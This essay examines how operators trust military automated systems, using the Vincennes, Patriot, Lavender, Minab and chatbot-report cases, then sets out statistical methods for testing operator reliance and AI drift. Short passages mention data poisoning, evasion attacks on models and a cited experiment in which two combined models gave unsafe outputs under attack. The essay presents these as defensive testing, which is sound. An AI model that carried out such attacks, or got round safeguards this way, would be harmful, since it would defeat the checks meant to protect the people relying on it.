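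The belief that the aircraft was an F-14 probably began with a quirk of the equipment. An operator selected the airliner as it left the airport and queried it with a device that received replies from a set distance. The device did not follow the selected aircraft unless the operator moved the setting by hand, and he did not move it for almost 90 seconds. By then the airliner was well on its way to the ship, but the device was still set to receive replies from near the runway. The operator announced an F-14 after the device, investigators think, picked up a military (Mode II) signal from an aircraft on the ground.

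Some of the crew looked for other explanations. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, an officer had a sailor check the airline schedule. The sailor found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and the two airports were in different time zones. Another officer jumped up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Two men on a nearby ship, the Sides, recalled judging the aircraft to be a pilgrimage flight and telling their tactical officer, who did not remember hearing this.

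In the last half minute, a petty officer reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, though his own screen would have shown it climbing. Three others supported him, but the investigators could not tell whether they had reached the same conclusion independently. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed the report on without checking the altitude on his own console. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The large screens that the senior officers shared could not show altitude in real time.

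Rogers had permission to fire at 20 nautical miles but held off, partly because he had detected no radar emissions from the aircraft. The crew broadcast nine warnings and got no answer. He turned the firing key when the aircraft was about ten miles away. Afterwards the crew reported that the target had been at 7,800 feet and descending. The investigators found that the aircraft had passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the missiles struck, as it fell into the sea.

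Medical advisers to the investigation suggested that stress had led the petty officer to distort what he saw to fit what he expected, which they called "scenario fulfilment". *The Vicennes incident* [sic] examines another possible explanation, that someone confused two track numbers. Aegis first numbered the airliner 4474 and then changed this to 4131. Data from another ship later assigned 4474 to a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away, and the tapes show that an operator on the Vincennes called up that number for five seconds. If the distant aircraft was descending, anyone who used the old number would have seen a descending altitude that was correct but belonged to the wrong aircraft. Fogarty found that no two aircraft shared the number 4131, but this does not rule out a mistake with 4474.

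When parts of the findings leaked, Time's headline, *Blaming Men, Not Machines*, summed up how people read them. The published report found that the crew had made mistakes and that Aegis had worked as designed, but it found no negligent or culpable conduct by any US naval personnel. It also found that Iran shared responsibility for letting an airliner fly near a battle. The chairman gave Iran the principal responsibility.

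The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. The chairman thought it unlikely to have determined the decision, while General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal and wrote that the air adviser's performance was open to question. Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the identification device follow the selected aircraft. Those recommendations are hard to reconcile with the finding that the machine was not at fault. Aegis measured the altitude correctly, but its designers had made the number easy to overlook and the stray signal easy to attribute to the wrong aircraft.

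### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003, one shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April, another shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed the pilot.

Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar transmitters, because the aircraft's flight path met the programmed criteria. In its 2004 summary of the board of inquiry's findings, the British Ministry of Defence explained that these criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly was not working, probably because of a power failure.

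The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. Their full communications equipment had not arrived, so they could not easily compare their screen with the wider air picture. Their training had focused more on recognising generic threats than on the weapons Iraq actually had or on spotting false alarms. They saw what appeared to be a missile coming at them and fired in self-defence. The board thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

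In the second shootdown, the software classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that, after the loss of the Tornado, units kept their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire by itself. When the false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers made ready, and the system fired because it was still in automatic mode. On this account, the people involved meant to prepare for an engagement, and nobody separately decided to start one.

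The British board listed several contributing factors and did not single out the crew for blame. The factors included the classification criteria, the Tornado's faulty equipment, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine, training and the battery's isolation. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view in a 2005 report on Patriot's performance. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, in which people cannot keep up, but Iraq launched few missiles and many friendly aircraft were flying.

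According to the board, Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties within reach of some 60 batteries. The batteries therefore had millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft, so even a rare fault mattered. If a fault causes one wrongful engagement in every million chances, two million chances would lead to two shootdowns on average. Two of the 11 targets that Patriot engaged, or 18%, were friendly, even though the system almost always treated friendly aircraft correctly.

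### What carries over to machine learning

Both systems mainly followed rules that engineers had written. A person could read Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, see that they were too broad and say how to narrow them. A trained classifier has no written rule to correct in this way. Its developers can retrain it with more examples of the aircraft it got wrong, but the new version may fail on something else. Crews can also learn a written rule's weakness in advance, for instance that a friendly aircraft descending towards the battery may look like a missile. Testers usually have to find a learned model's weaknesses by experiment, and its errors may not follow a pattern that an operator can see.

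The human lessons of these incidents apply to probabilistic AI much better than the technical ones, because they depend little on how the software reaches its output. Broad criteria in a rule-based system have the same effect as a low threshold in a probabilistic one. An early label such as "assumed enemy" influences how people read later information. A crew with one minute and no second source can do little except accept or refuse the output, whether it comes from a rule or a neural network.

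Language models add a difficulty because they can produce a plausible written argument for a false conclusion, whereas Patriot's false alarm was a symbol with no explanation.

### Lavender

Lavender is a machine-learning system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to estimate how likely a person was to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The Israeli publications +972 and Local Call brought it to wide attention in April 2024 with an investigation that Fortune (2024) described as an account of how the military identified people to assassinate. A second investigation, published by the *Washington Post* that December and republished by the NZ Herald, reported that each person received a percentage score. Belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing address or phone number could raise the score.

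Yuval Abraham's +972 investigation reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred and found that about 90% were right, after which the army authorised wide use of the lists. If the remaining 10% held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked, though not necessarily attacked. This estimate is rough at best, because the error rate depends on the score threshold commanders set for the list, and Abraham's sources said that the list's length varied with that threshold.

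Accounts differ on how long people spent checking. Abraham's sources described reviews of about 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The *Post* reported that vetting recommendations from Lavender and Gospel, its counterpart for buildings and other sites, took from three minutes to five hours. It also reported that the military had at first required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a prediction from Lavender, but cut this to one when the war began. One soldier said poorly trained personnel sometimes attacked people without any corroboration. Another source said that at certain times the only check was that the target was male. The accounts may describe different units or different weeks, so the longer review times do not disprove the shorter ones.

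The military denied the central allegation in April 2024, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one, that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. In a later statement quoted by the *Post*, it said that its tools had reduced harm to civilians and made a human-led process more accurate. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares the two sides' accounts. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, note that most public information about these systems comes from +972's reporting and that little is known about what data they process or how.

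Kahn and colleagues, citing the *Post*, think the reports of reviews lasting seconds are probably wrong. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence human commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. The relaxed corroboration rule supports this, since someone in authority decided that one source was enough. But the *Post*'s sources also describe attacks with no corroboration, which is close to what +972 had alleged. Commanders may have set a low standard, and some soldiers may not have met even that.

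Staff numbers give some further support to the view that policy mattered more than lack of time. The *Post* reports that about 300 soldiers worked in the target centre around the clock early in the war, and cites a historian's estimate that the military hit roughly two targets a minute at the peak. If each soldier worked eight hours a day, the centre had about 50 minutes of labour for each target struck at that rate. Many of the 300 had other work, and the staff also had to examine targets that were never struck. Even so, a 20-second review would have been partly a choice about how to assign staff.

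Senior commanders were poorly placed to judge that choice case by case. Former officials told the *Post* that the reports commanders received did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or from human sources, so commanders could not adjust their trust accordingly. An internal audit had found that some of the military's language software misinterpreted Arabic slang.

No official inquiry appears to have published findings on Lavender, so nobody has formally assigned responsibility for its errors. The military says an officer signs off on each recommendation, which places the decision with that officer. That account omits the commanders who changed the corroboration rule and decided how many civilian deaths were acceptable.

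### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Early reports put the death toll at more than 170, while later accounts put it at more than 150, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has investigated, but the fullest description of its findings comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* stresses that the Pentagon had not released the investigation.

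The error investigators can trace most clearly was in the intelligence. The school stood on land that once belonged to a military compound, and the main US targeting database still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports that commercial satellite images showed walls separating the school from the base by 2017, and painted walls and a football pitch in 2018. Some US analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database.

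The same article cites a *New York Times* report that targeting officials had used seven-year-old images, which did not show the school. But the commercial pictures suggest that images from 2019 should have shown it. The officials may have used older or poorer images, or they may have failed to recognise the school in the images they had. Newer images would have solved the first problem but not necessarily the second.

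Planners had little time to prepare the large opening assault, and Maven helped reduce some of the work from hours to minutes. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, the Pentagon had also cut the teams that assess risks to civilians, and no one from those teams reviewed the site.

AI's role is less certain. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. These accounts could both be true, because software can work as intended while its users rely on it for a check it does not perform.

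The public accounts do not establish what Maven displayed about this site, whether a model selected or ranked it, or whether the people who handled it were among those who expected a warning. NDTV nonetheless states that overreliance on AI was behind the tragedy. The New Indian Express more cautiously reports only that AI was part of a human targeting process that was working with a critical error. The evidence so far supports describing overreliance as one contributing factor that officials have alleged, alongside the old record, the haste and the missing civilian-harm review.

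After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the matter said the functions had already found some anomalies. Staff now have more reason to expect a warning, but nobody has published how many outdated records the functions miss, so an operator who sees no warning still cannot tell how much that should reassure them.

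The only published official finding on responsibility comes from a UN fact-finding mission. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The finding concerns the state and is not binding. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports. The US administration had at first tried to blame Iran for the strike.

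### False intelligence about a Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that a false intelligence report, written with the help of a chatbot, had nearly led US forces to board a Chinese vessel during the war with Iran. According to Ynet's summary, *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The system combined public information with classified intercepts and produced the false conclusion that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

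The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Military officials treated it like any other report. According to CNN's sources, armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the report more closely. They found that a chatbot had helped produce it and had misidentified the cargo, and they stopped the operation.

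The account rests on four anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the regional command whose information the analyst had used responded to CNN. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. It is also unclear what the analyst checked before circulating the report, or what prompted the late review. No public inquiry has identified who was responsible. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that officials told CNN the government has no single standard for checking AI-produced information. An inquiry might therefore have difficulty identifying which rule the analyst had broken.

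The second use of AI may have done more damage than the first, because it put a chatbot's answer into the standard format, where it looked like the work of an analyst who had weighed the sources. Readers who might have checked a chatbot's answer could no longer tell that this was one. In Gaza, too, senior commanders reportedly could not tell which findings came from algorithms.

### Which cases show overtrust

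The five cases differ in what people trusted and in what a test could have found out beforehand.

| Case | Most likely form of misplaced trust | What a test of operators could have revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Trust in colleagues' reports and in one stray signal | Whether officers check the altitude when someone reports a dive, and whether operators know that the identification device does not follow the aircraft |
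| Patriot | Overtrust in automatic classification | Whether crews recognise a false missile alarm caused by a friendly aircraft |
| Lavender | Overtrust among some reviewers, and a high tolerance of error among commanders | How many wrongly marked people reviewers detect in 20 seconds, in three minutes and in an hour |
| Minab | Possibly overtrust in a check that the software did not make | Whether staff expect a warning when a record is out of date |
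| Chinese ship | Probably overtrust by the analyst, then trust in a report of unknown origin | How many false findings survive into a finished report, and whether readers question them more when they know that AI was involved |

The Patriot case is the clearest example of overtrust, because official reviewers traced that trust to how the Army had trained its crews. The soldiers who shot down the Tornado relied on the software as they had been taught to and had almost nothing to check it against, so even in this case overtrust was not a personal failing.

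None of the cases is a clear example of undertrust. The Vincennes comes closest, because the crew acted against correct data that were available to them. But algorithm aversion means rejecting an output, and the air adviser never looked at the altitude. He trusted people more than he trusted his console, and the first of those people had relied on a machine's reading without knowing where it came from. Warning this crew about the dangers of trusting computers would not have helped, and might have made them even less likely to look at the screen.

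Lavender also shows the limits of calibrated trust as a standard. A commander who knows that one name in ten is wrong, and approves strikes on that basis, has an accurate belief about the system. Anyone who objects to his decision disagrees with how much he values the lives of the people wrongly marked and of those around them. He can use tests to estimate how many errors his reviewers will miss, but not to determine how many are acceptable.

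Undertrust is nearly absent from these cases, probably more because it goes unnoticed than because it is rare. People find out when a crew wrongly shoots down an airliner, but if an analyst rejects a correct label and the launcher drives away, usually nobody learns that the system was right. The cases also leave out the thousands of occasions on which people relied on the same systems without harm, so they can show how trust goes wrong but not how often.

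*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), by John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, reports that operational tests had already revealed problems with how Patriot classified tracks. Developers had not fully corrected these problems in later software, and operators' training and procedures did not include the information, so the crews in 2003 were relying on a system with faults that others in the Army had already documented.

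## What test evidence would justify an operator's trust

Test results such as the Army's on Patriot can justify an operator's trust only if they apply to her system and the conditions she is working in, and she knows about them. Safety engineers use an assurance case to show how such results apply. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use. The method is well established in Britain, where the Ministry of Defence, in its safety standard Defence Standard 00-56, asks contractors to make the case that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment.

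Richard and colleagues divide an assurance case into claims, evidence and the argument that connects them. They worry most about a case that has claims and evidence but no sound argument. If the claim is that analysts can safely use a truck classifier over woodland, and the evidence is 10,000 correct labels from the desert, the case will look complete even though the evidence has little bearing on the claim.

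### A chain of six claims

A claim has to be narrow enough for a test to refute it. "Analysts can trust the classifier" is too vague. A testable claim would be that when analysts review up to 40 nominations an hour from version 4, over open desert by day, fewer than one vehicle in 100 leaves review with a wrong label from the classifier. If the classifier is 95% accurate under those conditions, analysts must catch more than 80% of its errors. The commander would also need to limit how many correct labels analysts may overturn.

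The table breaks this down into six claims, each of which testers can check separately.

| Claim | Test | Data | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance is known for each condition of use | Run the classifier on images that its developers have never seen | Right and wrong labels, by condition | More errors than stated in any condition, or a condition with no data |
| Operators recognise those conditions | Change the light or terrain during other work | Whether they notice, and how soon | Analysts carry on as before after the classifier has passed its limits |
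| They predict the system adequately | Ask for forecasts on unseen cases | Forecasts compared with results | Forecasts no better than quoting the average success rate |
| They rely on it appropriately under realistic load | Run full shifts at wartime pace | Catch rate and wrongful rejection rate | A catch rate of 80% or less, or too many correct labels overturned |
| The pair meets the mission standard | Run missions with and without the system | Final decisions, time taken and harm from each kind of error | Results below the standard, or worse than with the older method |
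| The evidence applies to the fielded version | Replay recorded cases and monitor new inputs | Changed answers, and inputs unlike those tested | New kinds of error, or conditions that nobody tested |

The claims depend on one another. Testers can't grade an analyst's forecasts for dusk if nobody has measured how the classifier performs at dusk, and a good mission result with version 3 is weak evidence about version 4. The claims taken together are also less certain than any one of them. If each of the six has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 30%.

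Good results on the first claim do not guarantee the fifth. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that technical measures of a system's performance may not correlate directly with its performance in operations. It advises programme offices to keep revising their metrics with testers and operators. Revising metrics between tests is sensible, but testers should fix the metric and the pass mark before each test. Otherwise, a programme can choose whichever measure its system happened to pass.

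### How many trials it takes

Suppose a commander will accept the classifier only if it labels fewer than 1% of ambulances "hostile", and testers see no such failure in n independent trials. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. When n is large, that value is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 95% confidence, 100 trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3%, and ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 such trials.

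Each condition needs its own 300 trials, since a clean record by day is weak evidence of how the system will perform at dusk. The trials also have to be independent, so 300 frames of the same ambulance from one drone flight are closer to one trial than to 300.

A test that allows no failures will reject many good systems. A classifier that fails in 0.5% of cases, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. Testers can give it a better chance of passing by running a longer test and allowing one or two failures.

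| Failures allowed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

Testers must set the number of trials and the number of allowed failures in advance. If they plan 299 trials with no failures allowed, see one failure and then extend the test to 473 trials, they give a bad system a second chance to pass.

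Repeated trials cannot practically rule out very rare failures. Showing that a fault causes fewer than one wrongful engagement per million chances would take three million trials with no wrongful engagement. For such faults, testers have to rely on simulation, and designers on safeguards that keep the failure from causing harm.

Measuring operators takes even more cases, because testers can measure an analyst's catch rate only on cases where the system makes a mistake. To estimate a catch rate near 50% to within about 13 percentage points, they need about 60 system errors. If the system errs 5% of the time, that means 1,200 cases, or 28 hours of work at 1.4 minutes per nomination. For a margin of 5 points, they would need about 384 errors and 7,700 cases. The wrongful rejection rate is much easier to measure, because the system labels 1,140 of the 1,200 cases correctly. If analysts overturn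 5% of those labels, the margin is about 1.3 points.

To show with 95% confidence that analysts catch more than 80% of errors, as the desert claim requires, analysts would have to catch at least 54 of the 60 in the test, or 90%. Comparing two displays takes more cases. If a new display raises the catch rate from 50% to 60%, testers need nearly 400 errors with each display to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

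### Seeded errors

Testers can save time by seeding errors, which means replacing some of the system's correct labels with wrong ones. Raising the share of wrong labels from 5% to 20% gives them 60 errors in 300 cases instead of 1,200, which cuts the work from 28 hours to seven.

An analyst who keeps finding errors will look harder for the next one. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Analysts tested on outputs of which 20% are wrong will therefore probably catch a larger share of the errors than they would when using a system that errs 5% of the time.

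Testing at both a high and a low error rate can show how much the high-rate test overstates the share of errors analysts catch. If analysts catch 80% of errors when one label in five is wrong and 60% when one in twenty is, planners should use the 60%. The low-rate sessions have to be long, because habits take time to form. Forty analysts who each review 30 labels would produce the required 1,200 cases in 42 minutes, which is too short for them to become bored or complacent.

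Seeded errors also have to resemble the system's own. An analyst will easily spot a tank that a tester has relabelled as a bus, while the classifier's real mistakes tend to involve vehicles that are hard to tell apart. The best source is a record of the system's past errors. For groups of AI agents, Richard and colleagues suggest producing realistic faults by replaying failures from earlier trials or by altering correct outputs to match a published list of 14 ways in which such groups go wrong. They propose this as a test of the software, but the same faults would also test whether the officer supervising the agents notices them.

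### Many trials from few crews

Sixty errors reviewed by four crews tell testers less than 60 errors reviewed by 20 crews. People who work together share training, habits and a supervisor, so if a crew misses one kind of error it will probably miss the next one like it. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is zero if results from the same crew are no more alike than results from different crews and one if they are identical. When each crew reviews m errors, n errors are worth only about

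n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones.

If the correlation between results from the same crew (ρ) is 0.2, four crews that review 15 errors each provide the equivalent of about 16 independent errors. The margin of error on a catch rate near 50% is then about 25 percentage points, compared with 13 if all 60 errors were independent. Twenty crews that review three errors each provide the equivalent of 43 independent errors, with a margin of 15 points. Testing the same four crews for longer hardly helps, since even 1,000 errors per crew would be equivalent to only about 20 independent errors in total.

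This is awkward for the services because crews are expensive and a programme usually gets few of them. It also makes a report of "4,000 trials" hard to interpret without the number of people who took part.

A similar problem arises within AI agents. Each step an agent takes depends on the one before, so an early variation can change every later step, and an agent that remembers one trial carries information from it into the next. According to Richard and colleagues, errors linked in this way can make a result look more certain than it is. They cite a finding that in seven of ten recent designs for coordinating several agents, the reported effect was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

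### Right decisions for bad reasons

A correct decision does not show that the operator judged well. An analyst who accepts every label from a 90% accurate classifier has a 35% chance of a perfect score on a test of ten nominations.

Luck can also hide faulty reasoning in an analyst who does think about each case. Suppose she rejects the system's label of a truck as a launcher because it is parked near a mosque, and she assumes that no fighter would leave a launcher there. The truck turns out to belong to a farmer, so her rejection is recorded as a caught error. The same reasoning would lead her to dismiss a real launcher parked near a mosque.

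Testers can check what evidence an analyst relied on by recording which sources she opened and asking for her reason before they reveal the answer. People sometimes invent reasons afterwards, so a better method is to give analysts pairs of cases that differ in one relevant fact, such as whether a radar track supports or contradicts the AI system's label. An analyst who makes the same decision with the same confidence in both cases is probably not using the radar track, even if she says she is. It is also a warning sign if her decision changes when testers alter something irrelevant, such as the colour of the box on her screen.

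Richard and colleagues note that an agent's final answer can look acceptable even when the agent used the wrong tool or took an unsafe step along the way. They also note that approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes routine. A high approval rate cannot show which has happened, so they want testers to record when operators reject a recommendation and why.

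### Looking for the worst cases

Random sampling shows how often a system fails in ordinary conditions. An enemy will not choose cases at random, so testers also need people who search deliberately for failures. If a team finds 12 ways to fool the classifier in a week, it learns which conditions to add to the list of limits and how much effort an enemy would need. The result does not mean that the classifier's failure rate is high, and the 3/n rule does not apply to cases chosen for their difficulty.

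The Department of Defense manual on operational testing lists several techniques for such a search. Fuzz testing feeds the system random and unexpected inputs. Differential testing compares similar systems, since a disagreement may indicate a fault in one of them. Combinatorial testing covers interactions between conditions. Six factors with four settings each, such as light, terrain, height, weather, vehicle and camouflage, make 4,096 combinations, but about 20 well-chosen cases can include every pair of settings. The smaller set is efficient if failures arise when two conditions coincide, but Richard and colleagues caution that nobody has validated this kind of assumption for systems of AI agents.

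The manual also requires survivability tests to include attacks on the model itself. In data poisoning, an enemy corrupts the model's training or test data. In evasion, the enemy shows the model something designed to fool it, such as a truck under an unfamiliar cover.

Operators also need to take part in these tests. Testers could give an opposing team the classifier and the analysts' procedures, and let the team set out decoys and plant false radio calls. A decoy launcher may deceive both the classifier and the analyst, even if she studies the picture carefully. The test would show whether her second source exposes the decoy or whether the opposing team has managed to falsify that source too.

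Tests should also disrupt communications, because in an easy exercise the intercepted calls and radar tracks always arrive. Testers should cut some of them off halfway through a shift and delay the video by a few minutes without announcing it. They can then see whether analysts notice the delay and whether analysts stop nominating vehicles or carry on with less evidence. Trials should also match the expected pace of work, because a trial that allows five minutes for each nomination doesn't support a claim about 40 nominations an hour.

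### When the evidence expires

A test result describes one version of a system at one time. The National Academies point out that most current military models do not learn in the field, but a model's performance can change significantly with every update. Retrained models therefore need regression testing, in which testers repeat earlier tests to check whether anything has got worse.

Overall accuracy is a poor summary of a regression test because a more accurate version can still make errors that analysts do not expect, as with the canvas-covered trucks. If version 4 made 60 errors on 1,200 recorded cases, and version 5 corrects 40 of them but makes 20 new ones, accuracy rises from 95% to 96.7%, but half of version 5's errors are new. The first claim in the chain is now stronger, but the evidence for the third and fourth claims is out of date.

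Other changes affect other parts of the chain. The table suggests what should lead to new tests and training.

| Change | What to test again | What operators need |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, including a new language model behind the same screen | Recorded cases from every condition, then predictions and reliance if the errors have changed | Examples of the new errors |
| New region, season or enemy method | Performance there, and whether operators recognise the condition | Practice with cases from there |
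| New display or form of explanation | Reliance and mission results | Practice with the display |
| More nominations or fewer reviewers | Reliance at the new pace | More time per case if the catch rate falls |
| New tools, instructions or accumulated memory in an AI agent | Repeated runs of standard missions, then supervision | An account of what the agent now retains and can do |

A system's error rate can also rise because conditions in the field change, even if the software doesn't. A unit can watch for this by checking a random sample of labels each week, provided someone can find out what the vehicles really were. If the usual error rate is 5%, the unit might raise an alarm when 10 or more labels in a sample of 100 are wrong. That rule would give a false alarm in about 3% of weeks, or once or twice a year. If the error rate doubled to 10%, the rule would have only a 55% chance of detecting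 the change in any one week, but about a 96% chance of detecting it within four weeks. A unit that nominates targets every day may not be able to wait that long, which is a reason to take larger samples.

This arrangement works less well for AI agents because their behaviour can change without an update, and freezing their memory to prevent this may remove the ability that made them useful. Richard and colleagues describe some partial remedies. A unit can keep a frozen copy of the certified system, feed it a sample of live inputs and compare its answers with those of the system in service. It can reopen the approval when the agent's behaviour moves outside an agreed range, as is done in aviation and nuclear power. It can also approve a limited set of changes in advance, as US regulators allow for some medical devices. Many of these methods are untested in military command, and nobody has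 established how large a change in behaviour should count as significant.

Certifying a new agent by itself is not enough, because adding it can undermine the test evidence about all the others. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time from two models used together, although each complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone.

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which will use AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing and oversight throughout. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and concluded that the public record does not support broad claims about how such systems behave. If testing methods mature, it could support narrower claims,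 such as that an agent stays within a defined mission. The researchers leave open how to show that a person can supervise the agents. They say that until there are criteria for this, the promise of human oversight relies on an operator being present, without evidence that she is exercising oversight.

### What the Pentagon requires

On paper, US policy requires much of the test evidence that would justify an operator's trust. The Department of Defense manual, as issued in December 2024, requires operational testers to keep an independent set of test data that developers never see. This set must share no examples with the training data, represent real operations, and include cases unlike those the model has learned from. It should also grow over time. Withholding the data is a useful safeguard because developers who see the same test cases after every attempt will gradually fit the model to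 them.

For the last claim in the chain, the manual requires each programme to have a monitoring plan and to state which changes after fielding will trigger new tests. Testers must make it possible to detect drift in time and support ways for a unit to revert to an earlier version or a safer mode if performance becomes a problem.

The requirements for operators are looser. Testers must evaluate how well users can predict the system's behaviour and "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system". An analyst who trusts the classifier far too much would satisfy the second requirement as worded. The manual lets test agencies define an adequate test. This is reasonable for such varied equipment, but a programme could comply without estimating a catch rate. The manual excludes generative AI and also reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

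The Department of Defense's advisory guidebook of February 2025 says that comprehensive testing in the traditional sense is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because they are brittle, and that frequent software changes make it harder to generalise from any particular test. Among other measures, it suggests involving testers from the start of development and using formal methods, which prove mathematically that software has a certain property. Formal methods can prove, for instance, that a program never releases a weapon without authorisation, but not that a truck is hostile, because nobody can define hostility in terms of pixels.

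### What the testers can manage

The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) to Congress from DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing, covers weapons and software of every kind, so its figures reflect testing in general more than testing of AI. The office judged testing adequate for 16 of 26 systems, partly adequate for six and inadequate for four, much as in the previous nine years. Two of the causes it lists correspond to breaks in the assurance chain: programmes fielded systems early without operational testing, and they tested systems that were not representative of those they fielded.

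Ten of the office's 28 evaluation reports, all from early fielding or early operational tests, lacked the data for a full assessment of whether the system was effective, suitable or able to survive attack. The office could assess 11 systems for effectiveness and found four of them (36%) effective, compared with 53% over the previous nine years. With so few systems, that difference could easily be due to chance.

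Simulation usually replaces trials that are too dangerous or too numerous to run, but it has gaps too. DOT&E rejected one test plan and one master plan in the year, both because the programme lacked the resources to check its simulations against reality. The office says surveys are often the only way to collect evidence on workload, fatigue and frustration, which makes their design important. The report has individual articles on dozens of programmes but none on the Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon ordered to become a program of record only in March 2026.

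The office also has fewer people. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, about half its previous size. That August, staff shortages prevented it from observing a cybersecurity test of the Pentagon's office software. It now plans to study how recent cuts have affected the testing workforce across the department, and says that measuring the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems takes expertise in software integration and data analysis. This doesn't prove that tests of AI have become worse, but testing the chain of claims takes more trials, crews and retesting than testing older equipment did.

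DOT&E intends to overhaul its test policies and manuals under the Pentagon's Acquisition Transformation Strategy, which aims to field equipment faster. It wants to greatly reduce the separation between contractor, developmental and operational tests, and to use data from the first versions that units take into service. Pooling these data could supply the large samples needed for the statistical analysis. It could also weaken the evidence if a demonstration in which the contractor's own staff operate the system counts the same as a trial by an ordinary crew on withheld cases.

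### Fielding early and learning in use

The case for fielding AI quickly rests partly on the limits of testing. Plummer (2025), in *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted*, argues that operators come to trust a system through exercises, deployments and combat, not through meetings in conference rooms. Plummer, a former Army officer and Pentagon official, recalls radios that passed every laboratory test and then overheated in the field. He complains that AI programmes can pass most major reviews without meaningful input from operators, and wants Congress to require a formal assessment of operators' trust before a system enters production. He would also give units the money and authority to try out AI in the field and send feedback directly to the companies that make it.

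The National Academies say that treating AI like traditional hardware causes unnecessary delays, and that AI is distinctive partly because it depends so much on rapid improvement using feedback and data from users. If approval takes two years, a classifier may have to identify vehicles, camouflage and tactics that did not exist when its developers collected the training images. Delay also harms people if the older method makes more mistakes.

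Much of this is right, and some of Plummer's questions belong in any test plan, such as whether the system works with poor communications and whether it fails gracefully or catastrophically. His standard for trust is the weak point. He says that if operators defined trustworthiness, they would measure it by adoption, and he wants programmes to advance based on operators' demonstrated confidence. The artillery targeter who ended up clicking "accept" over and over would count as a success by both measures. Plummer's proposed review would be much more useful if it also measured what share of the system's errors those confident operators caught.

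Learning in use also requires feedback. A logistics unit discovers within days that a fuel demand forecast was wrong, but a targeting cell may never find out that its system made an error. The ten incomplete evaluations at DOT&E suggest that early fielding does not produce the missing evidence by itself.

Learning a system's error rate from real strikes can also harm people who did not choose that way of learning it. It takes 300 strikes without an error to show that fewer than 1% are wrongful. If the true rate were 5%, a unit could expect about 15 wrongful strikes in those 300, or fewer if it recognised the first one and stopped.

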